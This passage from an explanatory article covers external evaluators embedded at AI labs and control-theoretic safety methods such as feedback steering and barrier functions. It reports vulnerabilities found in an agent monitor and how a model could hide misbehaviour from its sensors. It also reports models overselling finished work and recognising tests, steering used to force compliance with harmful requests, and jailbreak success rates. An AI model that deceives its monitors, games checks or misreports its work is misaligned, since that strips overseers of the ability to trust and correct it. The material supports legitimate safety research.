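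- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

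Apollo and Transluce have different publication terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets a stricter limit. Transluce's staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind for which inside access matters most, but they may not publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

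Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers say the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

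These pilots have just begun, and Transluce's staff were due to start in early December. An earlier exercise suggests what the pilots might find. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

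Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. During the Anthropic assessment, one METR team member received a job offer from the company and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

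METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, which gives it an advantage over an ordinary auditor. But it accepts free use of the models and depends on developers for access. It has noted that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. That dependence seems a more serious problem than friendships, since disclosure and a second reviewer can do little about it.

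Anthropic likens its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can order changes. METR can only report, and Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Legislation could give evaluators a right to stay, and Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments might support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

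## The case for feedback control of model behaviour

An outside evaluator can report that a model has started to misbehave, but somebody else has to correct it, and by then the model or its users may have changed again. Supporters of feedback control want to build the correction into the system. They argue that no plan made in advance can handle every disturbance. Customers invent new tricks, suppliers replace models, and small mistakes add up over a long task. Written instructions and release tests are prepared before these events, whereas a feedback loop reacts to the resulting errors.

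### Drift and delay

Suppose staff at the refund shop check a sample of the agent's replies every week, and accept that 2% of all replies will break the shop's rules. Let x be the true rate of violations minus this 2% target, in percentage points. New tricks push the rate up by 0.1 points a week. If nobody reacts, x reaches 5.2 after a year.

The shop can respond by sending more conversations to human staff when x is high. If each week's correction removes a fraction k of the excess, then

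x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 − k·x(t)

If k = 0.5 and x starts at zero, x rises to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and eventually settles at 0.2, where the weekly correction (half of 0.2) cancels the weekly drift of 0.1. The excess can't settle at zero, because the correction would then be zero while the drift continued. Engineers call this remaining excess a steady-state error. Here it equals 0.1/k, so a stronger correction makes it smaller but never removes it.

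An integral term removes it. The shop keeps a running total, I(t), of every week's excess so far, and adds a correction in proportion to that total:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 − 0.5·x(t) − 0.1·I(t)

While x is above zero, the total grows and the correction grows with it. The loop settles only when x is zero and the total is 1, which gives a permanent correction of 0.1 a week.

Stronger corrections can also overshoot or destabilise the loop. In the simple loop without the integral term, the distance from the resting point changes by a factor of 1 − k each week, so the loop is stable for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 1.5 the factor is −0.5. The shop overcorrects every week, but by half as much each time, and x soon settles near 0.07.

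Now suppose staff need a week to read the sample, so that each correction uses last week's figure:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1 − k·x(t−1)

We can test for stability by assuming that a deviation changes by a factor z each week, which gives z² = z − k. When k is above 1/4, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so x swings up and down, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k each week. The loop is therefore stable only for k between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, the excess still settles at 0.2, after briefly reaching 0.25. At k = 1.5, which worked on fresh data, using data one week old makes the swings grow by about 22% a week. The agent becomes steadily less reliable, with x peaking at 0.2 in week 2, 0.46 in week 8 and 1.31 in week 13.

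Longer delays permit only very gentle corrections, which is a strong argument for measuring often. If the shop relied on year-old figures, k would have to stay below about 0.03, and the rate would settle at least 3.3 points above its target.

But frequent measurements also need to be accurate. A weekly sample of 200 replies has a typical sampling error of about one percentage point, ten times the weekly drift. With k = 0.5, the shop would react to that noise and push the true rate up and down by about 0.6 points. A smaller k would reduce these swings but leave a larger steady-state error. To bring the sampling error down to 0.1 points, the shop would have to check about 20,000 replies a week, which is realistic only with software.

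### The Alignment Control Stack

Control engineers have long handled trade-offs like these. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that their mathematics should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier thinks too much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise. Researchers also lack a shared map of where each safeguard acts, so they can't easily predict how two safeguards will affect each other.

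Perrier proposes such a map, the Alignment Control Stack. It has ten layers, each with its own measurements and controls.

| Layer | Example of a measurement | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Chip temperature and power use | Lower the chip's voltage and speed |
| 2. System software | Log of forbidden operations | Confine the program to a sandbox |
| 3. AI framework | Size of training updates | Cap updates that are too large |
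| 4. Model architecture | Gap between training and test performance | Change or shrink the network |
| 5. Training process | Error on held-back data | Change the data or the training objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Toxicity of replies | Filter a reply or pass it to a person |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Effect of altering an internal part | Steer the activations |
| 8. Preference and reward | Human ratings of answers | Train on human feedback |
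| 9. Multi-agent and social | How often agents cooperate | Change incentives or communication rules |
| 10. Societal impact | Incidents and job losses | Pass laws and set standards |

The layers affect one another. Poor training data at layer 5 can defeat a good filter at layer 6, and harm at layer 10 can lead, very slowly, to a law that changes how developers train models. The map is useful because designers who use it must state what a safeguard measures and what it can change, but it does not show how strong the correction should be.

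For that, Perrier offers a toy model that joins layers 5 and 6. Let w be the list of the model's weights, u the change that training makes to them, and y a score for behaviour, such as toxicity:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise
y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

The list c shows how much each weight contributes to the score. The controller is designed to hold y near a target while keeping the weights and the updates small. It can't measure w directly, so a Kalman filter estimates it by combining a prediction with each new noisy score. A second formula turns the estimate into the next update. If the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), engineers can design the filter and the formula separately, and together they still minimise the expected total penalty for missing the target and for large weights and updates.

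These assumptions leave out most of what makes language models hard to control. The toy model treats the weights as hidden and c as known, but a real developer can read every weight and doesn't know how the weights produce behaviour. In a real network, the effect of one weight depends on the other weights and on the prompt, so no fixed c exists.

A single score also reveals only one combination of the weights. Noise can build up in the other combinations without changing y, so the filter's uncertainty about them grows without limit. A model could therefore become more deceptive while its toxicity score stayed on target. Gaussian noise also makes extreme events vanishingly rare, whereas one successful trick on a forum can suddenly change an agent's behaviour.

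Perrier presents the model as an illustration and answers several such objections. One is that any measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and Perrier replies that this affects every method that optimises something. Perrier also points out that robust control allows for errors in the engineer's model of the plant, and that game theory allows for an opponent. These are the right tools to name, but robust control needs a limit on how wrong the engineer's model can be. Nobody has established such a limit for a large language model, and the paper contains no experiment that could do so.

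### Feedback during self-improvement

Arguing for feedback is more ambitious when AI systems help build their successors. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself, and the improved version makes the next improvement. A common worry is that any small flaw in the first system's values will grow with each round, so developers must get those values exactly right at the start.

Some alignment researchers compare trying to give the first AI system perfect values to trying to reach Mars by choosing a perfect launch angle. A gust of wind during the launch would make the rocket miss by millions of kilometres. Spacecraft reach Mars because engineers measure and correct their course on the way. Similarly, these researchers argue, the first AI system would only need values good enough to start from, provided that developers checked and corrected each new version.

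Feedback control requires sensors for every important way a model's values can go wrong, and a way to correct each one, such as retraining or steering. Developers also need some definition of the target, but they don't need a full theory of the system, just as a thermostat needs no model of the weather. Unlike rocket engineers, they can pause after each round and test for as long as necessary. That would remove the delay that made the shop's loop unstable at k = 1.5, although a company that pauses may fall behind its competitors.

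Critics answer that drift is a lesser danger than a first system that already has a wrong goal and accepts correction only because it is too weak to resist. As it becomes more capable, it may work out that resisting serves its goal better. Unlike a rocket, it could also mislead the people monitoring it. If its misbehaviour exceeds the target by x percentage points and it hides h of them, the sensor reads x − h. An integral term will then bring the reading to zero but leave the true excess at h, so the developers will think the loop is working perfectly.

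Some evidence suggests that both sensors and corrections can fail. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current models often oversell their work and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. People also find such claims hardest to check on those tasks. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 showed little deception in tests partly because it recognised them. The same article notes that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, can recover from steering, so the effect of changing its activations may not last. This evidence does not establish that the models have hidden long-term goals.

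The critics' reply limits the case for feedback but does not refute it. Feedback is well suited to gradual drift that a sensor can detect, provided the system does not work against the sensor. It cannot show that the system was not already working against the sensor at the start.

Researchers have begun to test loops of this kind on a small scale. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that acts during training. The reward has several parts, and when one begins to dominate, the controller shifts weight back to the others. The researchers trained models for five passes through the data, with and without the controller. It made almost no difference during the first pass. The uncontrolled runs began to worsen in the second or third pass, while the controlled runs kept improving. One uncontrolled run lost 9.35 points on a benchmark of answer quality. The controller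 used feedback to limit drift and protect answer quality, but the researchers did not measure safety in this comparison.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied a weaker form of self-improvement, in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revised its answers to 189 tasks up to 20 times each. Software calculated a "Goal Drift Index" from changes in the answers' meaning, wording, structure and statistics, and stopped the revisions if the index passed a threshold. Average quality rose by 18.3% on programming tasks but only 3.8% on questions that test truthfulness. The truthfulness answers also broke the researchers' constraints 170 times, and more than half of these violations involved made-up information.

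The software stopped the process without steering it back, so it was closer to a monitor with an off switch than to a feedback controller. The results may also be unreliable, because the paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. There is still no theory for systems that change their own improvement procedures. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists two open problems: how to tell whether repeated self-modification will stabilize, and how to limit it so that a system's objectives don't get out of control.

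### Activation steering as a PID controller

Researchers have gone furthest with feedback on a smaller target, the activations inside a language model. Many factories and robots use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, which combine the two corrections from the shop example with a third that reacts to how fast the error is changing. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) applied PID control to steering activations in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

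Suppose researchers want to make a model less toxic. In ordinary steering, they run the model on toxic and harmless texts and record the activations at every layer. At each layer k, they subtract the average toxic activation from the average harmless one. The result, r(k), is a steering vector, a list of numbers that gives the direction from toxic to harmless. When the model is in use, software adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations.

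Nguyen and colleagues show that this is proportional control, with layers in place of weeks. The vector r(k) is the error, because it measures how far the activations are from where the researchers want them. The push is a fixed multiple of it, Kp·r(k). For small deviations, the average error e follows

e(k+1) = A·(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k)

where u is the push, A describes how a layer transforms a small change, and w is a disturbance. The disturbance arises partly because a layer treats different texts differently, so a push based on the average doesn't suit them all. If A is 1 and w is 0.1, this is the shop's equation again. Proportional steering therefore leaves a steady-state error for the same reason that the shop's violation rate stuck 0.2 points above its target.

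PID steering uses a larger formula for the push:

u(k) = Kp·r(k) + Ki·[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + Kd·[r(k) − r(k−1)]

The integral term, with strength Ki, adds up the errors from earlier layers. It cancels the part of the disturbance that steering the activations can counteract, which may not be all of it. It also tends to overshoot, because the accumulated total keeps pushing after the error has reached zero. The derivative term, with strength Kd, pushes back when the error is falling quickly. In a test on a randomly initialised network 150 layers deep, proportional steering left the error at a nonzero value. Adding the integral term brought the error to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller.

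The researchers can build the vectors one layer at a time, applying the push at one layer, passing the altered activations to the next, and measuring the error again. They take all these measurements on training texts, and the finished vectors stay fixed when a customer types something new. The method therefore uses feedback during design but runs open-loop afterwards, so if the vectors don't handle a customer's wording, it doesn't measure or correct the failure.

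The researchers tested toxicity with 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, ran the test ten times, and counted toxic replies with an automatic classifier. They compared PID steering with six existing steering methods, some in more than one version. The table gives results for the strongest of these, a sequential method called Mean-AcT.

| Model | Toxic replies, unsteered | Mean-AcT | PID steering |
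|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |

Steering clearly reduced toxicity about eightfold. PID steering's advantage over Mean-AcT is less certain because the gaps are about as large as the reported spread in results, although a second test with an AI judge also ranked PID steering first. Steering slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama.

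The researchers also used PID steering to make models obey harmful requests they would normally refuse. It succeeded in 94.85% of attempts on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 93.26% for ordinary steering. The gap was much wider on a version of Gemma2-9B trained further to keep refusing, where PID steering succeeded in 34.75% of attempts and the next-best method in 23.12%. Whether a better controller makes a model safer therefore depends on the target someone chooses for it. In a third experiment, on an image generator, PID steering produced stronger cyberpunk and steampunk styles at medium settings but preserved slightly less of the original content.

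### Measuring while the model writes

A feedback loop has to measure the model in use if it is to react to a new customer. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop called CLABS, which measures at every token how closely the current activations match the desired direction. The error is the difference between this measurement and a target level. CLABS sets the probability of steering that token from the current error and a fading average of recent errors, so it steers more in response to a steady slide towards toxic language than to one odd word, which has little effect.

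CLABS leaves many tokens unsteered because each push moves the activations away from those seen in training, which harms the model's writing. Barrier-based steering, which pushes only near the edge of a safe set, has a similar aim. The researchers tested CLABS on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering the models to reduce toxicity or add fear or sadness. When only a few tokens could be steered, CLABS had two to three times the effect of steering the same number chosen at random. On the emotion tasks, steering about half the tokens achieved roughly 90% of the effect of steering them all.

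CLABS also damaged the text less than steering every token did. The researchers measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable. On ordinary instructions, Gemma's perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 41.2 when every token was steered towards less toxic language, and 23.9 when CLABS steered half of them. But a simpler gate with no memory, which looked only at the current token, did nearly as well when the researchers allowed more steering. Most of the benefit seems to come from measuring at all, and memory seems to help mainly when little steering is allowed.

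Eshraghi and colleagues proved that their loop is stable for a stated range of settings if the model responds linearly to steering. The fading average gives old errors less and less weight, so it reduces the steady-state error but does not remove it. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) instead uses a full running total of errors in diffusion language models, which refine a passage over several steps. Under a similar linear assumption, its controller brings the error to zero even when the strength of the model's response is unknown. Neither proof covers the full, non-linear model.

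Both controllers are also limited by their sensors. They act on an internal measurement that may miss the harm that matters, just as the shop's payment log misses false promises. For example, a toxicity sensor would not detect a problem in a polite promise of money the shop doesn't owe.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies PID and learned controllers to robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. On the LIBERO benchmarks, the learned controller steered the models while keeping task performance above the baseline. However, the learned controller needed separate training for each task, and the researchers tried only a few steering concepts.

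None of these studies reports using its controller in a product, and there appears to be no public record of any deployed product that uses feedback steering. The closest documented case is Steer, a tool from Ramp that lets users push a model towards a chosen concept. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Ramp tested 1,280 configurations of Gemma 3 27B to choose the layers and strengths. Ramp calibrated the strengths in advance, and ZenML describes no component that measures the steered text and adjusts the strengths in response.

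## The case for mathematically defined safe sets

Feedback corrects errors only after they happen, which is too late for irreversible harms, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records. To prevent such harms, supporters of safe sets define the acceptable states mathematically and design a controller that never lets the system leave them.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will keep a system within its safe set. An audit that finds no failures in 3,000 trials only limits how high the failure rate could be, whereas a proof covers every sequence of actions, including those nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. The proof need not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so a company could replace the model and keep the safeguard. Engineers also have to write down their assumptions, so critics can challenge them directly.

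### A spending limit that shrinks

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it always stays inside it. Take an agent that may spend money from an account whose balance must not fall below a floor. Let h be the balance minus the floor, in dollars. The safe set contains every state in which h is zero or more, and h is the barrier function. To keep the account in the safe set, the engineer can require every action to satisfy

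h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives this condition and the result that goes with it: if h starts at zero or above and every action satisfies the condition, h never becomes negative. The proof is short. Each step leaves at least a fraction 1 − γ of h, so after k steps at least (1 − γ)^k of the original amount remains, and that can't be less than zero.

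With γ = 0.5, the agent may spend at most half of h at a time. If h is $100 and the agent proposes a $70 purchase, a safety filter cuts it to $50. The next cap is $25, and if the agent spends all of that, the one after is $12.50. The agent's purchases never total more than $100, however many it makes.

A smaller γ makes the approach to the floor more gradual. At γ = 0.1 the first cap is $10. At γ = 1 the agent may spend the whole $100 at once, and the condition becomes an ordinary spending limit. A gradual approach leaves more room for mistakes near the floor and gives people more time to notice that the agent is heading there, though an ordinary limit would protect the account just as well if nothing ever went wrong.

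### When the measurement is wrong

Now suppose the true h is 20 lower than the measured h, perhaps because a $20 payment has not yet reached the ledger. The filter allows the same three purchases as before.

| Purchase | Measured h before | Cap | True h afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | $50 | 30 |
| Second | 50 | $25 | 5 |
| Third | 25 | $12.50 | −7.50 |

The third purchase breaches the floor even though the filter has applied its rule correctly every time, because the guarantee depends on how accurate the measurement is.

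Most barrier methods assume that the controller knows the true state (*Safety Under State Uncertainty*, 2025). *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced the usual remedy, which is to choose an action that would be safe in every true state consistent with the measurement. This works only if the measurement error has a known limit. If the ledger is never wrong by more than $20, for example, the filter can subtract $20 from each reading. The caps become $40, $20 and $10, and the true balance stays above the floor, but $20 goes unused when the ledger is right. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the idea on a Segway that estimated its position with a camera.

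Unexpected changes after the action can also take the system out of the safe set. If the bank takes an unannounced $5 fee at every step, then in the worst case h(next) = 0.5h − 5, and h settles at −10. The original set is no longer forward invariant. A slightly larger set with a floor $10 lower is forward invariant, provided that the filter can pay money back in when h is negative. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which such a larger set stays invariant.

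In this example the floor drops by the largest error per step divided by γ. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a result of the same form for barriers that work on a learned, compressed description of a system, where the error is the mismatch between the description and the real system. A barrier inside a language model has a similar mismatch, because it acts on activations while people care about the text. Nobody has established a limit on that mismatch.

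### The smallest correction

For a system that changes continuously, such as a moving car, the condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The positive number α plays the part of γ. If h starts above zero, it can shrink no faster than h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never reaches zero. To turn this into a limit on actions, engineers describe the system as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

where x is the state, u is the action, f is how the state changes by itself and g is how the action affects it. The condition then becomes

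∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)·u) + α·h(x) ≥ 0

where ∇h, the gradient, points in the direction in which h rises fastest. At any given moment everything here except u is a known number, so the filter only has to check a simple linear inequality. Many actions usually satisfy it, and the filter picks the one closest to the agent's proposal:

minimise |u − u(proposed)|², subject to the inequality above

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the combination, and engineers have since applied barrier functions to robots, vehicles and satellites.

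For example, an agent might propose to spend $40 a day on advertising and $30 a day on stock. If h is 100 and α is 0.5 per day, the total may not exceed $50 a day. The closest permitted plan is $30 for advertising and $20 for stock, because cutting $10 from each changes the proposal least. The filter would not change a proposal of $20 and $10.

The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but real filters act at intervals. At $50 a day the agent reaches the floor in two days, so a filter that runs only every three days lets it overspend by $50. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) restores the guarantee with a stricter condition that covers everything the system could do before the next check.

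Even then, the nearest safe action may not be useful. With $50, the agent may be unable to buy any part of a $70 item, and there is nothing halfway between deleting a file and keeping it. Barriers work better when an action can be scaled down. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes filters that adjust a language model's commands to a machine before the machine acts on them. Researchers have also put barriers inside language models and built related filters around language-model agents. All the evidence that these work comes from benchmarks and simulations.

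### Barriers learned from examples

Harmful text, unlike a bank account, has no obvious barrier function h. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) therefore trained neural networks to act as barrier functions, a method they call BarrierSteer.

The researchers took 400 kinds of harmful request from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and set aside 80 for the final test. They used nine attack methods to try to get a model to comply with the other 320, and an automatic classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe. They recorded the activations at the model's 20th layer for every token, about 2.75 million examples per model. Each example took the label of its whole reply, so even the harmless opening words of a harmful answer counted as unsafe. The researchers then trained four small networks per model so that all four would output zero or more for activations from safe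 replies, and at least one would output a negative number for activations from unsafe replies.

When the model is in use, software evaluates the barriers at every token. If none is negative, it leaves the activations alone. Otherwise it merges the barriers into one function B, a smooth approximation of the lowest of them, and computes a correction. Let z be the current activations and v the change since the previous token. The software replaces v with

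u = v + c·∇B(z),  where c = max(0, −(∇B(z)·v + α·B(z)) / |∇B(z)|²)

This formula is the exact solution of the quadratic program when there is one barrier. The correction moves the activations in the direction that raises B fastest, and only as far as the barrier condition requires. Because the software uses a formula, it takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token. SaP, the most similar earlier method, searches for its correction in 100 small steps and takes 191 milliseconds. In one test, the steered model took 12% longer to write replies than the unsteered one.

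The researchers tested four open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. The table shows each result without and then with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
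| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer almost eliminated successful attacks of the types it had trained on, even for new kinds of harmful request. Harder, adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tunes the prompt against the defended model, still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time. The models kept most of their general ability and refused harmless requests only slightly more often, but Qwen2's mathematics score fell by almost half, and weaker steering did not restore it.

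These results depend heavily on the strength setting α. Tran and colleagues report using α = 0.01, but in their comparison of strengths, the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 appear at α = 0.1. At 0.01, adaptive attacks on Ministral succeeded 61% of the time, not 20%. At α = 1, adaptive attacks on Qwen2 succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests in a test of overcaution, up from 28% without steering.

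The barrier's geometry seems to help. When the researchers used the learned barriers only for detection and responded with a fixed push, as in ordinary steering, attacks on Gemma still succeeded 18% of the time. Another fixed correction reduced this to 12.5%, and the full method reduced it to zero. Barriers can also be added one at a time. On Qwen2, the researchers trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. The harmful share of replies fell from 22.8% to an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and to 0.9% with all 14. A developer could therefore respond to a new kind of harm without retraining the model.

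The formal guarantee is much weaker than the one for the bank account. If the activations are already outside the learned safe set, a correction multiplies the violation by e^(−α), which reduces it by only about 10% at α = 0.1, so one correction may leave them outside. The theorem also applies to B, not to the text. Later layers can still turn activations that B classifies as safe into harmful words, and B may be wrong about kinds of harm missing from its training data. Tran and colleagues acknowledge both problems, claim no worst-case guarantee and do not consider the method ready for production.

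The attack results also depend on the labels. The same automatic classifier labelled the training replies and scored the final ones, so if it misses some kind of harm, BarrierSteer may not learn to prevent that harm and the test will not reveal the failure.

### Keeping away from the edge

An ordinary barrier keeps a system inside the safe set but may let it travel right along the edge, where a small error can push it out. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use a barrier Lyapunov function to keep text generation at a distance. In their filter, h is a toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token. They choose a minimum margin ε and define a penalty

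V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε))

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 at h = 0.3, 2.4 at h = 0.11 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The researchers also set a target clearance, here 0.3, and require

dV/dt ≤ −β·(V(h) − V(0.3))

where β is a positive number that sets the speed of recovery. Whenever h is below 0.3, the filter has to bring the penalty down. The penalty can never become infinite, so h can never reach ε. It stays at or above 0.3 or its own starting value, whichever is lower.

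The proof applies only to an idealised transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in which activations change continuously instead of layer by layer. The filter must also act continuously, with no limit on the strength of its corrections, and the toxicity classifier must be smooth. If the text starts close to the margin, it must already be moving away from it fast enough. Real models have separate layers, round their numbers and choose tokens partly at random. Singh and colleagues leave all this out of the proof and claim nothing about deployed models.

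The researchers tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens and one attention head, the component through which one token influences another. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. Neither filter let the text cross the threshold. But in 1.3% of trials h fell below the margin of 0.1, which the theorem rules out. This probably happened because the software made its corrections at intervals, though they have not confirmed it.

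To keep the extra distance, the new filter pushed about 56 times as hard as the ordinary one. The new filter helped most against moderate interference. When an adversary disturbed the control signal, the text crossed the threshold in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. When the researchers doubled the disturbance, the figures were 65% and 78%. They did not test the simpler remedy of keeping the ordinary barrier and moving its threshold inwards by 0.1.

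### States with no safe way out

Every state in the safe set must also have at least one available action that keeps the system in the set. The spending example meets this requirement because an agent with a bank account can always stop buying. A moving car may not meet it. Suppose a car travels at a constant 10 metres per second, has a minimum turning radius of 12 metres, and is heading straight for a long wall. Five metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything, but steering can no longer prevent a crash. The distance to the wall is therefore a poor barrier function.

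Engineers can use a safety value function instead. If ℓ is the distance from failure, then

V(s) = the maximum, over all ways of acting from state s, of the smallest future ℓ

V is how close the system will come to failure under the best possible control from now on. The largest possible safe set consists of the states where V is zero or more. For the car, V is the distance to the wall minus 12. At 15 metres V is 3, because a sharp turn now leaves 3 metres to spare. If the car drives straight on for another half-second, it will be 10 metres away and V will be −2. A filter that acts every half-second therefore has to intervene at 15 metres, a second and a half before the car would hit the wall.

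To compute V, engineers work backwards from the consequences of each action. If action a leads from state s to state s′, its value is

Q(s, a) = min(ℓ(s′), V(s′)),  and V(s) is the highest Q available in s

If Q is negative, the action leads to failure or to a state from which failure is unavoidable. The action with the highest Q is the best fallback, so the same calculation can be used to detect an unsafe action and choose its replacement.

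*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), applied this idea to language-model agents. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with about a billion weights that takes a description of the situation and estimates Q for each action. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which showed which actions eventually led to a crash. Training for driving took 66 hours on one graphics card.

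In the driving simulation, the car must pass two round obstacles and reach the end of a track. The driver reads the positions as text and chooses left, right or straight on. The researchers first let each system drive by itself.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on an AI judge's view of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
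| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed fairly close to the filter with access to the true state, which suggests that a model can learn a useful value function from text. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT models is less informative because those models had no training on this track, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning time.

ReGuard was less good at recognising danger. The researchers checked whether its fallback could still save the car after each proposed action. When it couldn't, ReGuard flagged the action only 56% of the time (a true negative rate of 0.56, with "safe" as the positive result). It passed 99% of the safe actions. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. GPT-5 flagged 92% of the dangerous actions but passed only 2% of the safe ones.

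In a second test, the guardrails supervised three other language models and took over only when they detected danger. ReGuard gave the highest success rate for all three, without retraining. The researchers also tried a monitor that predicted only whether the very next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a separately trained recovery driver. That driver reached the goal 81.9% of the time when driving alone, but it hardly helped in this test because the monitor raised the alarm too late. This is the main argument for training detection and recovery together, since an alarm has to sound while the fallback can still work, and that timing depends on what the fallback can do.

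Pandya and colleagues also tested a shopping agent. The cart held up to ten items, and the agent could remove at most five before checkout to bring the total under $50. Removing any item lowers the total, so a filter that looks only one step ahead would approve every removal. But an agent that removes the cheap items first may use up its five removals while the total is still too high. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), compared with five (62.5%) for the same small model without the training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without special training. With so few carts, one more failure would have lowered either score to 75%.

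ReGuard has no formal guarantee, because a neural network only estimates Q. It also needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs. Such a simulator is easy to write for a shopping cart with fixed prices, but much harder for a refund agent whose customers lie, argue and change their minds.

### A risk limit computed from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter that has a formal guarantee and doesn't need a simulator. The filter limits the probability that an agent will do something irreversible during a task.

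The engineer first reduces the agent's situation to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write to files, whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has received confirmation. Ordinary logs then show how often each outcome followed each type of action. From these the software computes R(k, s), an upper limit on the risk of harm within k steps of state s:

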